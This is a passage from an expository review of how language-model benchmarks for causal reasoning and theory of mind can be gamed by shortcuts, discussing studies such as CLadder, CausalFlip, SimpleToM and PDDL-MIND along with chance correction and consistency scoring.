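A CLadder question normally begins with some background and a description of the causal graph. Clarke and colleagues removed the background, the graph or both, which left the questions without determinate answers by the standards of causal inference. The accuracy of five leading models still fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

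But a reader may still be able to infer the deleted graph from the remaining text. The question about the married couple lists the probabilities by what the husband and wife do, so a reader could guess the arrows and assume, as people ordinarily do, that no other causes are involved. A model that rebuilt the graph this way and then did the calculation would lose very little accuracy. It would still be reasoning about causes, although it would be relying on an assumption that the text no longer supports.

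Replacing the graph would be a better test than deleting it. In the syrup example, the correct answer from the same figures is "no" if severity influences who takes the syrup, and "yes" if the syrup influences severity. A model that gives the same answer in both cases is not using the graph.

Clarke and colleagues also deleted the first probability, the second, or all of them. Accuracy fell further, but the models remained 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from random guessing. This is harder to explain as causal reasoning, because a model cannot calculate with numbers it doesn't have, but it could still make an educated guess. Anyone who knows that smoking causes cancer has a good chance of guessing the direction of the effect in a story about smoking, and CLadder's easy version makes most directions predictable. The experiment therefore shows that many labels can be guessed without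 the numbers, but not that models guess when they have them. A test-maker can report scores on incomplete and complete questions side by side, so that readers don't take everything above 50% as evidence of inference.

### Changing names and single words

CLadder replaced the nouns in its questions with nonsense words, and accuracy hardly changed. This is good evidence that the models tested did not depend on familiar causes and effects. It does not show whether they used shortcuts based on comparing numbers, because the probabilities and sentence templates stayed the same.

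Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, got a different result from a similar change. They replaced variable names with placeholders, so that "smoking" became X₁ and "cancer" became X₂, and tested five open models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters:

| Level of question | Original names | Placeholders | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 50.8% | 51.2% | +0.4 |
| Intervention | 61.8% | 54.2% | −7.6 |
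| Counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% | −2.7 |

The accuracy of nine larger models on intervention questions fell from 64.2% to 57.5%. Yu and Zhou conclude that the models' accuracy comes largely from memorised associations between words, not from causal inference.

The models' accuracy could not fall far, since guessing gives about 50%. They also could not reason before answering, because Yu and Zhou scored each answer by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the reply. DeepSeek-R1, which does reason first, lost only 3.2 points, although about a fifth of its replies contained no usable answer. Qwen2.5 14B, one of the five smaller models, improved markedly after seeing five sample questions with answers. It then scored 72% on the questions with placeholders, compared with 64% on the original questions without samples.

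The replacement also garbled some questions. In one example from Yu and Zhou, "freckles" becomes X₃ in the figures, but the question is about the chance of X₂, which stands for "treatment". In another, figures for people who "drink coffee" are followed by the question "Will X₂ coffee increase the chance of ringing X₁?" A wrong answer to such a question is poor evidence that a model relies on familiar names.

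Yu and Zhou argue that bad grammar cannot be the main cause, because placeholders made no difference to accuracy on CLadder questions that already used nonsense words. But replacing one nonsense word with another is less likely to make a sentence ungrammatical, and the models already scored close to chance on those questions. The results by story topic are better evidence for their explanation. Accuracy fell by 21 points in stories about vaccines, where most readers have firm expectations, and rose by 9 points in stories about water.

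The losses were much larger on CRASS and e-CARE, two benchmarks of everyday causes and effects. When Yu and Zhou replaced every noun, the nine larger models lost about 30 points on CRASS and 18 on e-CARE. But these questions depend on knowing what ordinary things do, and replacing the nouns removes that information. Nobody can say what happens when X₁ falls on X₂ without knowing whether X₁ is a feather or a brick. One would therefore expect even a good reasoner to lose many points.

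Clarke and colleagues made much smaller changes, deleting one token at a time from questions for GPT-5.2 and running each version 100 times. In one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" reduced accuracy from 100% to almost zero. On a nearly identical question, GPT-5.2 was right only 8% of the time, but removing any one of several tokens raised its accuracy to nearly 100%.

The researchers take this as a sign that the model relies on superficial patterns, but hasty arithmetic could also explain it. These questions require a weighted average, and the experiment seems to have used GPT-5.2 without its reasoning mode. Reasoning first raises the model's accuracy on questions of this kind from 75% to 99%. A person who estimates a sum at a glance may also change their answer after a trivial change to the page. Repeating the experiment with reasoning on would help separate the two explanations.

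### Taking the same models to CounterBench

CounterBench is a separately produced set of counterfactual questions that use abstract variable names but are phrased much like CLadder's. Clarke and colleagues gave 1,200 of its questions to seven GPT models and four open models. Every model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%, and the four open models scored between 59.2% and 71.5% after training on CLadder.

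These results show that a high score on CLadder does not guarantee a high score on a similar test, but they don't show why. If the GPT models' CLadder scores came from the same patterns the forest used, those patterns should have helped them on CounterBench too. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the leading models do not seem to use the same combination of features.

It is also strange that eleven models of such different ability all scored within about two points of 50%. GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% even with reasoning, on a kind of question it had mostly answered correctly in CLadder. The instruction to answer in one word might have interfered, or the models might have given the same answer to nearly every question. CounterBench's labels might also depend on a convention that its text doesn't explain. The forest's 79% shows that the labels follow a pattern, but wrong labels can follow a pattern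 too. Someone would need to recompute the labels and count each model's yes and no answers before treating this as a failure of causal reasoning.

Clarke and colleagues recommend always comparing a language model with a simpler model trained on the benchmark's public data. For CLadder, this means comparing GPT-5.5's 95% with the forest's 87% instead of with 50%. The eight-point difference is more informative than the total score, particularly because GPT-5.5's lead is largest on the counterfactual questions, where the forest did no better than chance.

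### Pairs of questions with opposite answers

A test-maker can also design questions so that a likely shortcut gives the wrong answer. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) uses pairs of questions about the same events that have opposite answers. One pair is about the monsoon season, which increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams. The correct answer is "yes" when the question is whether the monsoon increases both, and "no" when it is whether umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon. One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set. A model that repeats the answer to the most similar training question will get the test question wrong.

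With only this pair, a model could still learn that the answer to one form of question is always "no", so Wang and colleagues wrote other pairs with the answers reversed. For example, typing practice increases typing speed and "city budget week" affects neither, so the answer to the question about a direct effect is "yes". They also varied the phrasing and balanced the variations.

The researchers tested one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 1,000 questions for each of three causal structures:

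| Training | Common cause | Chain of causes | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Answers with written reasoning | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| The same, with the reasoning gradually removed from the training target | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

Training on answers alone barely helped. Wang and colleagues attribute this to reliance on similar wording, but a model that copied the answer from the matching training question would have scored close to zero. The result fits better with a model that learned very little from the answers, or with several habits whose effects partly cancelled out.

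Training with written reasoning helped much more. The reasoning consisted of standard sentences, such as a statement that there is no causal path from one event to another. The model may have learned to examine causal structure or to choose the right standard sentence. Either way, it needed outside knowledge, such as the fact that rain increases umbrella sales, because the questions do not include the causal graph. Its success also depended partly on how the reasoning was presented. When the researchers put irrelevant text before the reasoning in the training examples, accuracy fell by an average of 16 points with fully written reasoning and 9 points with the gradual method.

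The same design would work for beliefs. A training story might have Priya at lunch while Tom moves the ticket, and a nearly identical test story might have her watching him from her desk. A model that matches the test story to the training story would give the wrong answer.

### Small changes to belief stories

Researchers have been altering belief stories since early 2023, when Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass false-belief tasks. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took Kosinski's stories and changed a detail in each. In the story about Sam, who finds a bag of popcorn with the label "chocolate", GPT-3.5 then had to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of":

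| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent. | 95% |
| Sam cannot read. | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that it is popcorn, and she believes the friend. | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself. | 87% |

Ullman made four similar changes to a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is away. When asked about Mark, who had moved the cat himself, GPT-3.5 still gave a 99% probability that he thinks the cat is in the basket.

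Ullman argues that a few failures can outweigh many successes, using multiplication as an example. If a machine gets 100 small products right, such as 5 × 5, but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should credit it with 99% success at multiplying. The failure suggests that it has memorised answers and never learned the method. This argument is strong if the failure is systematic, but a single failure can also have an incidental cause. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 changed its answer to "popcorn" when the sentence was about what Sam loves eating, but an accidental extra space in the prompt changed it back to "chocolate". Ullman also accepts that some errors may come from misunderstanding the scene rather than the character's beliefs.

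Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, turned Ullman's alterations into a larger test. The title refers to a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Kosinski's original set had contained only false beliefs, so Shapira and colleagues added stories in which the label on the container is accurate. With the altered stories, this made 183 questions. Each type of story rules out different rules that a model might be following:

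| Rule | False label, closed bag | True label, closed bag | False label, transparent bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name what the label says | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Name whatever is not in the bag | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Name what is in the bag | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Work out what the character has learned | Right | Right | Right |

A benchmark needs both the first and the last type of story to separate the bottom row from the other three. The best of the 15 models that Shapira and colleagues tested scored about 70% on the whole set. On a different test, about tactless remarks, the best model did worse than a program that always gave the most common answer.

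The bottom row doesn't specify how the model works out what the character has learned. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) cites research suggesting that models may be able to solve current benchmarks without explicitly simulating mental states as people do, and calls such benchmarks unsuitable for studying theory of mind in machines. This objection matters for claims that a model reaches its answers as people do. The narrower claim that models can infer beliefs from what characters have seen allows any procedure that works in all three types of story.

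### Models that reason before answering

GPT-3.5 is out of date, and newer models might have been trained on Ullman's paper. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, therefore wrote new stories with the same kinds of alteration as his. They gave one point for each of 14 questions when both the answer and the reasoning were right, and half a point for a near miss. Claude scored 10 with its reasoning mode on and 7 with it off. GPT-5 scored 9.5, and DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini scored 9 each.

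Most of the alterations that had made GPT-3.5 fail no longer caused serious trouble. With reasoning off, Claude at first said that a boy who had put toys in a shoe box and labeled it falsely would believe the label, but it corrected itself when asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but does not give them a new kind of theory of mind. The difference between 10 and 7 is only suggestive because there were so few questions, but it is consistent with the gains from reasoning on CLadder.

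No model solved the two alterations in which the character should be able to see the moved object. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu then comes back into the room, and the model is asked where he will look. The correct answer is supposed to be the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view. De Haan and colleagues suggest that models fail because they cannot picture the scene.

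The problem may be in the story itself. Ullman's version of this alteration includes the sentence "John looks around the room", but the new version says only that Adu enters and doesn't know what happened while he was away. A reader could reasonably answer that he will look at the chest first and then notice the flower. Asking people the same questions would show whether the models made a mistake or the label is too strict.

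Altered stories can also reveal a bias in the opposite direction. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier study that used a reworded version of ToMi, the collection of Sally-Anne stories. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1, early examples of models that reason before answering, scored 96% to 100% when a character's belief was false but only 36% to 49% when it was true, so o1 would have looked almost perfect on a test with only false beliefs. The smaller o1-mini scored 60% on both. GPT-4o, an older model without this training, scored 39% on false beliefs and 81% on true ones.

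o1-preview and o1 may have learned to answer as if characters in such stories are mistaken. Wrong labels could also contribute, since ToMi's generator is known to have classified some false beliefs as true beliefs. If the reworded version inherited those errors, o1 lost marks for correct answers. Only a check of the labels can decide between the two explanations.

### Results from 41 open models

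Studies of a few commercial models can't show how common a weakness is. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models with public weights. Like Rivière and colleagues, they used 192 short passages that vary whether the character sees the move and whether the last sentence uses "thinks" or "looks for". The passages also balance the order of the two places, so a model cannot succeed by always choosing the first or most recently mentioned place.

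Only 14 of the 41 models (34%) responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models reached 74.5%. People who each read a single passage were right 82.7% of the time. Larger models generally did better, but none of the seven models in a supplementary test, most with about 70 billion parameters, scored above 73.4%.

These figures come from comparing the probabilities of two words at the end of a passage, so the models could not reason before answering. The sample also excludes the leading commercial systems. The results are therefore good evidence of what many open models do immediately, but not of what the best current systems can do with time to reason.

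Both people and models were more likely to choose the old location after "thinks" than after "looks for", whether or not the character had seen the move. The effect was about as large in people as in a typical model. The verb may have this effect because speakers often say that somebody "thinks" something when it is untrue. But what the character had seen influenced people much more than it influenced any of the models. A model that uses a surface cue may still be making an inference, so the test-maker also has to measure how much the relevant facts change its answers when the cue stays the same.

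### Harder data or better checking?

Few makers of belief benchmarks report tests like these. Soubki and Rambow (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, surveyed 16 studies that tested theory of mind in language models. Almost all had looked for problems that a person would notice, but fewer than half had checked for patterns that only a machine might exploit. None of the studies that made such checks found models doing better than people on any measure. All five that reported or implied better-than-human results had left the checks out. (One of the five had no human scores, so Soubki and Rambow estimated how people would do.)

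To find out why, they trained three small, old language models on four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Did the original study find models better than people? | Accuracy of the small trained models |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | Yes (estimated) | 97–100% |
| BigToM | Yes | 93–97% |
| FANToM | No | 66% on yes/no questions, 49% on multiple choice |
| Common-ToM | No | 61% |

Soubki and Rambow suggest that SimpleToM and BigToM may simply be easier than the other benchmarks, or may contain patterns that give the answers away. They consider such patterns likely. But high accuracy after training doesn't show which explanation is right, because a small model can also learn a simple task properly. Accuracy on BigToM could also be high because its 5,000 items are versions of only 200 stories. Unless the researchers kept all versions of a story together when they divided the data, the small models trained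 on stories almost identical to those in the test.

Checking a dataset lowers scores on it only if the test-maker then removes the patterns that the check reveals. Soubki and Rambow found just one study that had tried to identify and correct such patterns. In the other studies, the checks can't explain why models scored below people. A more plausible explanation is that researchers who worry about shortcuts also tend to write harder material, such as FANToM's long conversations in which people come and go.

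However, the datasets were not harder for people. Human accuracy averages about 83% on the six datasets whose makers reported results for a trained model, and about 84% on the four where measured human scores were lower than a model's. So if the checked datasets are harder, they are harder only for models. That could be because they have fewer shortcuts, or because long conversations and video are harder for models than for people.

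The number of studies is also small. Only six of the 16 reported a check on the finished dataset, and all five better-than-human results came from the other ten. If those five results were distributed at random among the 16 studies, this would happen about 6% of the time. The association is suggestive, but it doesn't show that shortcuts produced those results.

An experiment on a single dataset would be more informative than a comparison across datasets. A researcher could find the BigToM questions that a small trained model answers correctly from surface features alone, remove them, and test people and large models on the rest. If the large models' lead disappeared while human accuracy stayed the same, shortcuts would be a likely cause of that lead. If accuracy fell for both people and models, the removed questions were probably just easier.

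## Separating inference about beliefs from reading and record-keeping

To work out where Priya will look for her ticket, a model has to read the sentences correctly, keep track of where the ticket is and who was present when it moved, and infer what Priya believes. A model that wrongly answers "the drawer" could have failed at any of these steps. It may have misread the story as saying that Priya moved the ticket herself, or it may have read every sentence correctly but lost track of her absence. The error is a failure to infer a belief only if the model kept track of her absence and still gave the ticket's real location.

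Accuracy alone doesn't show which of these failures occurred. If any slip spoils the answer, a model that gets reading, tracking and inference each right 90% of the time, independently, will score about 73%. A model that reads and tracks perfectly but infers correctly only 73% of the time will get the same score. A model can also make a mistake and still answer correctly, since one that overlooks the sentence about Tom will say "the folder".

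One way to separate the steps is to do some of them for the model and measure how much its score improves.

### Giving the model a verified record

Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PDDL-MIND*, tested whether models fail at belief questions because they lose track of events. They used the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation from 1998 for describing actions to planning software. Their method has five steps:

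1. The researchers write a fixed list of seven actions, five physical (move, open, close, grab and drop) and two for conversation. Most have preconditions, which must hold before the action can happen, and each has effects. For example, a person can open a container only if both are in the same place. Afterwards the container is open and the person has seen everything in it.
2. A language model reads the description of the setting and lists who and what is where at the start.
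3. The language model translates the story into a sequence of actions from the list.
4. An ordinary program executes the actions in order. It skips any action whose preconditions don't hold, and otherwise updates the record, including what each character has seen and heard.
5. The language model receives the question with this verified record and reasons its way to an answer.

In one story from MMToM-QA, the benchmark of simulated people looking for things in apartments, Karen is in the kitchen:

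| Translated action | Program's decision | New objects that Karen has seen |
|---|---|---|
| (Start) | | Fridge, kitchen table, microwave |
| Move from kitchen to fridge | Skipped | None |
| Open fridge | Executed | Two dish bowls, a bottle of wine |
| Close fridge | Executed | None |
| Open microwave | Executed | A salmon, a condiment bottle, a bag of chips |
| Close microwave | Executed | None |

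The question is whether Karen has been trying to get the chips or a remote control. The remote control is the better answer because she saw the chips and left them. The model's response correctly stated that she hadn't taken the chips and might be looking for something else. It still drew the wrong conclusion, choosing the chips on the grounds that nothing she did pointed to a remote control.

The program skipped the first action, presumably because a fridge is not a room that Karen can enter. However, it accepted a similar mistake in a story about David, who walks up to a kitchen cabinet. The model translated this as David leaving the kitchen for the cabinet. The program can reject events that the rules forbid, but it never reads the story, so it cannot detect a permitted event that didn't happen.

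### What the record changed

Yi and colleagues compared this method with asking the same models to reason step by step from the story alone. Besides MMToM-QA, they used MuMA-ToM, its counterpart with two interacting people, and FANToM's conversations:

| | GPT-4o, story alone | GPT-4o, with record | Claude Sonnet 4.5, story alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with record | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
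| **MMToM-QA** | 61.4% | 88.3% | 69.4% | 90.9% | 82.5% |
| Beliefs | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 92.7% | |
| Goals | 43.5% | 85.7% | 51.5% | 89.0% | |
| **MuMA-ToM** | 41.8% | 88.8% | 58.6% | 88.6% | 93.5% |
| Beliefs about the apartment | 57.8% | 88.7% | 66.7% | 95.6% | |
| Helping or hindering | 31.1% | 92.0% | 44.4% | 82.2% | |
| Beliefs about the other's goal | 37.0% | 83.3% | 64.0% | 87.5% | |
| **FANToM** | 45.3% | 78.5% | 40.5% | 79.3% | 91.7% |

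The gain on MMToM-QA is slightly smaller than reported. The scores from the story alone are consistent with a sample of four goal questions for every three belief questions, while the scores with the record are consistent with the full benchmark, which has equal numbers of each. If both question types were weighted equally, GPT-4o would score 64.4% from the story alone, and the gain would be 24 points instead of 27.

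The researchers also ran the method without verification, so the model answered from its own unchecked list of events. Listing the story's events accounted for a substantial share of the improvement, and verification accounted for most of the rest. When the model also had to invent the rules for what each action does, the results became unreliable.

Yi and colleagues examined 40 of GPT-4o's remaining failures by hand, 20 from each household benchmark. The record was wrong in 13 of them, and in the other 27 the record was right but the reasoning was wrong. They estimate that a perfect record would reduce the error rate from about 12% to about 8%. They conclude that the benchmarks mostly measure how well models read stories and keep track of events, and that failures to reason about beliefs account for much less of the gap between models and people.

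The MuMA-ToM results fit this conclusion well, since scores on all three kinds of question rose sharply. On MMToM-QA, nearly all of the improvement came from questions about goals. GPT-4o's score on belief questions rose by only six points, and Claude's fell slightly. Goal and belief questions use the same sort of story, so a model that had lost track of what Karen saw should have done badly on questions about her beliefs too.

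The scores on goals also look too low for a model that had only lost track of events, since guessing would give 50% on these two-choice questions. GPT-4o scored 28.5% on goals with another method Yi and colleagues tried, which splits the story into parts and asks the model for a summary of the situation after each one. Unless many of its replies contained no usable answer, something other than chance was leading it to the wrong option. It may often have made the mistake from Karen's story and assumed that people want whatever they come across. The record could then have helped by listing what a character had seen and passed over, which would prompt the model to reason differently as well as help it remember.

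### Who saw what

Besides the positions of objects, the record lists what each character has seen and heard, and the researchers' rules determine those lists. In the Sally-Anne story, if the record shows that Sally saw the marble only in the basket, a model can infer her belief just by knowing that people go on believing what they last saw. Whether the rules only keep a record or also do part of the belief inference depends on where one draws the line between the two.

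*Perceptions to Beliefs* splits belief inference into two steps, working out who perceived each event and working out what they therefore believe, and tests them separately on versions of ToMi and FANToM. Eight models from 2023 and 2024 were fairly good at the first step, averaging 78% accuracy on ToMi and 93% on FANToM. Giving the models the correct list of who had perceived each sentence hardly improved their answers about false beliefs. It helped more to delete the parts of the story that the character had not perceived, so that the models no longer had to ignore them.

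These results seem to contradict Yi and colleagues', but the two studies gave their models different information. A model given a list of who perceived each sentence still has to work out what a character knows by the end, whereas the PDDL record has already collected this for each character. The models in *Perceptions to Beliefs* were also older, apart from GPT-4o. Yi and colleagues' conclusion is largely right for MuMA-ToM if collecting what a character has seen counts as record-keeping, but if it counts as belief inference, their method does part of what the benchmark was supposed to test. They acknowledge that the gains may come partly from how well their rules fit these benchmarks, rather than from a general improvement in theory of mind.

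*UserHarness* answered questions using only rules, with no language model. It scored 100% on ToMi, 93.7% on MuMA-ToM and 91.3% on MMToM-QA. The researchers had refined the rules by looking at the test questions, though not at the answers. The scores show how regular these benchmarks are, but the questions may still require inference about minds, because the researchers had built such inferences into the rules, which cover how beliefs change and how people act on them. On BigToM, whose stories a language model wrote in more varied prose, the same approach scored only 6.75%, compared with 95.4% when a language model helped to read the stories and check the reasoning.

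Errors on FANToM are harder to explain as failures of record-keeping. Even with a verified record of who heard each remark, GPT-4o scored 13 points below people. (*FANToM* also reports 87.5% for people, but this is the share of question sets they answered entirely correctly, so it isn't comparable with an average over single questions.) In Yi and colleagues' comparison, an earlier method that proposes and weighs hypotheses about characters' mental states scored 87.4%, although it may have been tested on slightly different questions.

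However, the remaining errors on FANToM are not necessarily failures to infer beliefs. Some questions require a list of everyone who knows a fact, and *FANToM* gives no credit if any name is missing or wrong. To answer from the record, a model has to find the remark that contains the fact and copy out everyone who heard it, so it could fail by choosing the wrong remark or miscopying the names.

### Knowing what Mary knows and predicting what she does

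The opposite problem arises when a model correctly reports what a character knows but then mispredicts what she will do. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, test for this with stories of only two sentences, so that there is almost nothing to keep track of. In one, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary takes it from a supermarket shelf to the cashier. The benchmark has three questions about each story:

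- **Mental state:** Is Mary likely to be aware of the mold?
- **Behavior:** Will she pay for the chips or report the mold?
- **Judgment:** Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "believes", so the model has to know that nobody can look through a Pringles can. They cover ten kinds of situation, including hidden defects in second-hand goods and the contents of locked phones. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all judged valid in every respect. Guessing gives 50% on each question:

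| Model | Mental state | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.8% | 22.1% | 49.3% |

Another story shows how a model can go wrong between the first question and the second. Emily is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbor sees her. When asked what the neighbor will do, GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the snake was dangerous and the neighbor would put safety first. It concluded that the neighbor would keep away and call animal control. It never considered whether the neighbor could know about the snake.

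Models did better on questions about behavior and judgment when Gu and colleagues included the mental-state question and the model's own answer in the prompt. On behavior, GPT-4o's score rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. On judgment, Claude's score rose from 24.9% to 84.1%, but GPT-4o's only from 15.3% to 42.2%. The reminder contained nothing the model had not already worked out, but it signaled that the character's knowledge was relevant. The models had apparently been failing at what Wagner and colleagues call the first step of theory of mind, deciding whether somebody's mental state matters.

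High scores on the mental-state questions are weaker evidence of understanding than they appear. The main character is unaware of the problem in every story, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, got 92% of these questions right but only 22% of the behavior questions. A preference for "no" would explain this at least as well as an understanding of what people know. Not every model has this preference, since GPT-3.5 scored only 36.5% on the mental-state questions.

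The correct answer to the judgment question is likewise always that the action was reasonable, so GPT-4o's score of 15.3% means it called the action unreasonable in about 85% of stories. Fixed answers may also explain why the small trained models in Soubki and Rambow's study scored 97% to 100% on SimpleToM, since a model that has learned the answers to two of the three question types can get them right without reading the story. Adding stories in which Mary does know about the mold, perhaps because a friend told her, would show how much of the gap between the questions comes from models favoring one answer regardless of the story.

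### Missing ability or unused knowledge?

In October 2026, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* examined whether models lack the ability to apply what they know about mental states or have the ability and fail to use it. It defines the gap as

Δ = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

where explicit questions ask what somebody's mental state is, and applied questions ask what follows from it. On SimpleToM, Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4% on mental states and 27.5% on behavior and judgment together, a gap of 71.9 points. Its overall score of 51.5% conceals this completely. A gap of zero isn't necessarily good news, since a model can be equally bad at both.

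The researchers gave three small open models different kinds of help. One was Gu and colleagues' reminder. Another was a solved behavior question in the prompt. They also briefly trained each model on the solved question before testing it, then undid the training before the next test question:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-oss 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mental state**, no help | 83.4% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
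| **Behavior**, no help | 50.7% | 28.9% | 69.6% |
| With a reminder | 62.0% | 63.2% | 74.8% |
| With a solved example | 60.5% | 66.0% | 73.4% |
| With a reminder and training | 66.4% | 69.7% | 77.3% |
| **Judgment**, no help | 74.0% | 26.2% | 3.1% |
| With a reminder | 85.4% | 34.0% | 17.6% |
| With a solved example | 45.4% | 14.0% | 26.8% |
| With a reminder and training | 86.4% | 33.7% | 18.7% |

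All three kinds of help improved predictions of behavior, and the reminder alone produced most of Llama's improvement. The researchers conclude that standard tests understate what the models can do, but that the results don't show whether the models had all the necessary knowledge and ability from the start.

The judgment scores are harder to interpret because the correct answer never varies. A solved example about behavior made two of the models much worse at judgment, and Qwen was better at judging actions than at predicting them, although a judgment is supposed to build on a prediction. A change in how readily the models say "reasonable" in general could produce these results without any change in their reasoning about Mary.

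On DynToM, a benchmark about mental states that change over five scenes, the researchers gave the models a table of the correct beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions in each scene. The table is equivalent to Yi and colleagues' record with the mental states already filled in. Accuracy rose only from 35.7% to 42.2% for Qwen, from 19.7% to 22.0% for Llama, and from 13.0% to 14.5% for GPT-oss, where guessing would give about 14%. Many of these questions ask how a belief changed between scenes, so the table should provide most of what a model needs to answer them. The models may have been unable to use a long table, or the answer options may not have matched it well.

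All of these models are small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and the scoring compared the probabilities of the answer options instead of letting the models write out their reasoning. The gap may be narrower in the strongest current systems. But SimpleToM's results suggest that reasoning before answering does not guarantee a narrower gap, since GPT-5 reasons first and still scored 34 points lower on questions about behavior than on questions about mental states.

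### Reporting difficulty by component

Yi and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers write down the rules of their stories and then test a model with no fixed rules, with unverified events and with a fully verified record. If the verified record nearly solves the benchmark, they argue, it mostly tests reading and state tracking. A finer version would add one kind of help at a time and keep what characters perceive separate from where things are. For the question "Where will Priya look for the ticket?", the versions could be:

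| Version | Added to the story | What a rise from the previous version suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | |
| 2 | A list of events: Priya leaves, then Tom moves the ticket. | The model had misread the story. |
| 3 | The situation after each event: the ticket is in the drawer and Priya is at lunch. | It had lost track of people or objects. |
| 4 | Who perceived each event: Priya did not see the move. | It had not worked out what she saw. |
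| 5 | Her belief: Priya thinks the ticket is in the folder. | It had not inferred her belief or had not considered it relevant. |

Errors that remain in version 5 are failures to predict a person's action from a stated belief. The test-maker can divide the errors in the last row further by also asking, in version 4, what Priya believes. If the model answers that question correctly but still mispredicts where she will look, it has inferred the belief without applying it.

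Every version should use the same questions, so that a difference in scores can't come from a different mix of beliefs and goals. As in other belief tests, half of the stories should have a character who knows the truth. The test-maker can also change the added information to check that the model uses it. If both the story and version 4 say that Priya watched the move, the answer should become "the drawer". People should answer the same versions. If they also get a question wrong until they read version 4, its story is probably unclear.

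Suppose a model scores 60%, 68%, 72%, 93% and 96% on the five versions. It mostly has trouble working out what the character saw. Yi and colleagues would count that as state tracking, while *Perceptions to Beliefs* would count it as the first half of belief inference. If the test-maker publishes all five scores, readers can apply either definition.

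## Scoring answers and comparing them with people's

A score of 70% can be impressive or barely better than guessing, depending on how many answers the model could choose from. Whether it is above the human level depends on which people took the test and how the researchers marked their answers.

### What guessing earns

Suppose a question about Priya's ticket has four options. If exactly one is correct, a random guess succeeds 1 time in 4. If one or more may be correct, there are 15 possible answers, so a random guess succeeds 1 time in 15. Switching to the second format therefore lowers scores even if the model understands the story equally well, which may explain much of the drop between formats in MovieGraph-ToM.

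Chung and colleagues tested 12 models on nine benchmarks with between 2 and 15 options per question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 72.2% on two-option questions from FANToM and 64.9% on Hi-ToM, which has 15 options. A common correction for guessing is

corrected score = (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

where *s* is the score and *c* is the chance level. Luna's corrected score is 0.44 on FANToM and 0.62 on Hi-ToM, so the lower percentage reflects the better performance. The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all the options. A model that can rule out half of Hi-ToM's containers will guess better than that, so the corrected figure is only approximate.

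A model can score near chance because it makes systematic errors, not because it is guessing, as GPT-4 did in tests by Jin and colleagues. It scored 48.0% overall on the text version of MMToM-QA, whose questions have two options. It was right 97% of the time on one type of question about true beliefs, but only 12% on a matching type about false beliefs. When a character had opened a container and left without taking anything, GPT-4 correctly inferred her goal only 2.7% of the time.

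Scores also depend on which questions and responses researchers include. Chung and colleagues mainly tested Jev, a model that picks from a list of options and gives a probability for each. Averaged over the nine benchmarks, Jev scored 73.2% and GPT-3.5 scored 71.6%. Without the benchmarks' control questions, GPT-3.5 scored higher, at 70.9% to Jev's 69.1%. In another experiment, models had to choose both the right answer and the right reason for it. Jev succeeded 78.2% of the time and Luna 77.6%, but 7.5% of Jev's responses were invalid or failed, compared with almost none of Luna's. The researchers counted these responses as wrong. If they had left them out, Jev would have scored about 85%. Counting them as wrong makes sense for somebody choosing a component for a product, but it mixes formatting errors with errors of inference.

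### Requiring every answer to be right

A consistency score is the share of scenarios in which the model answers every related question correctly. If a model answers each of five questions correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all five right in about 59% of scenarios (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

Errors on related questions are seldom independent. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and each scenario has five questions, its consistency score, the share of scenarios with all five answers correct, depends on how the errors are distributed. The score is 90% if the model gets every question wrong in some scenarios and none wrong in the rest, but 50% if it never makes two errors in one scenario. Consistency therefore captures information that average accuracy does not, but it is also more sensitive to faults in the benchmark. If 2% of the labels are wrong at random,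 even a perfect reasoner will have all five answers marked correct in only about 90% of scenarios.

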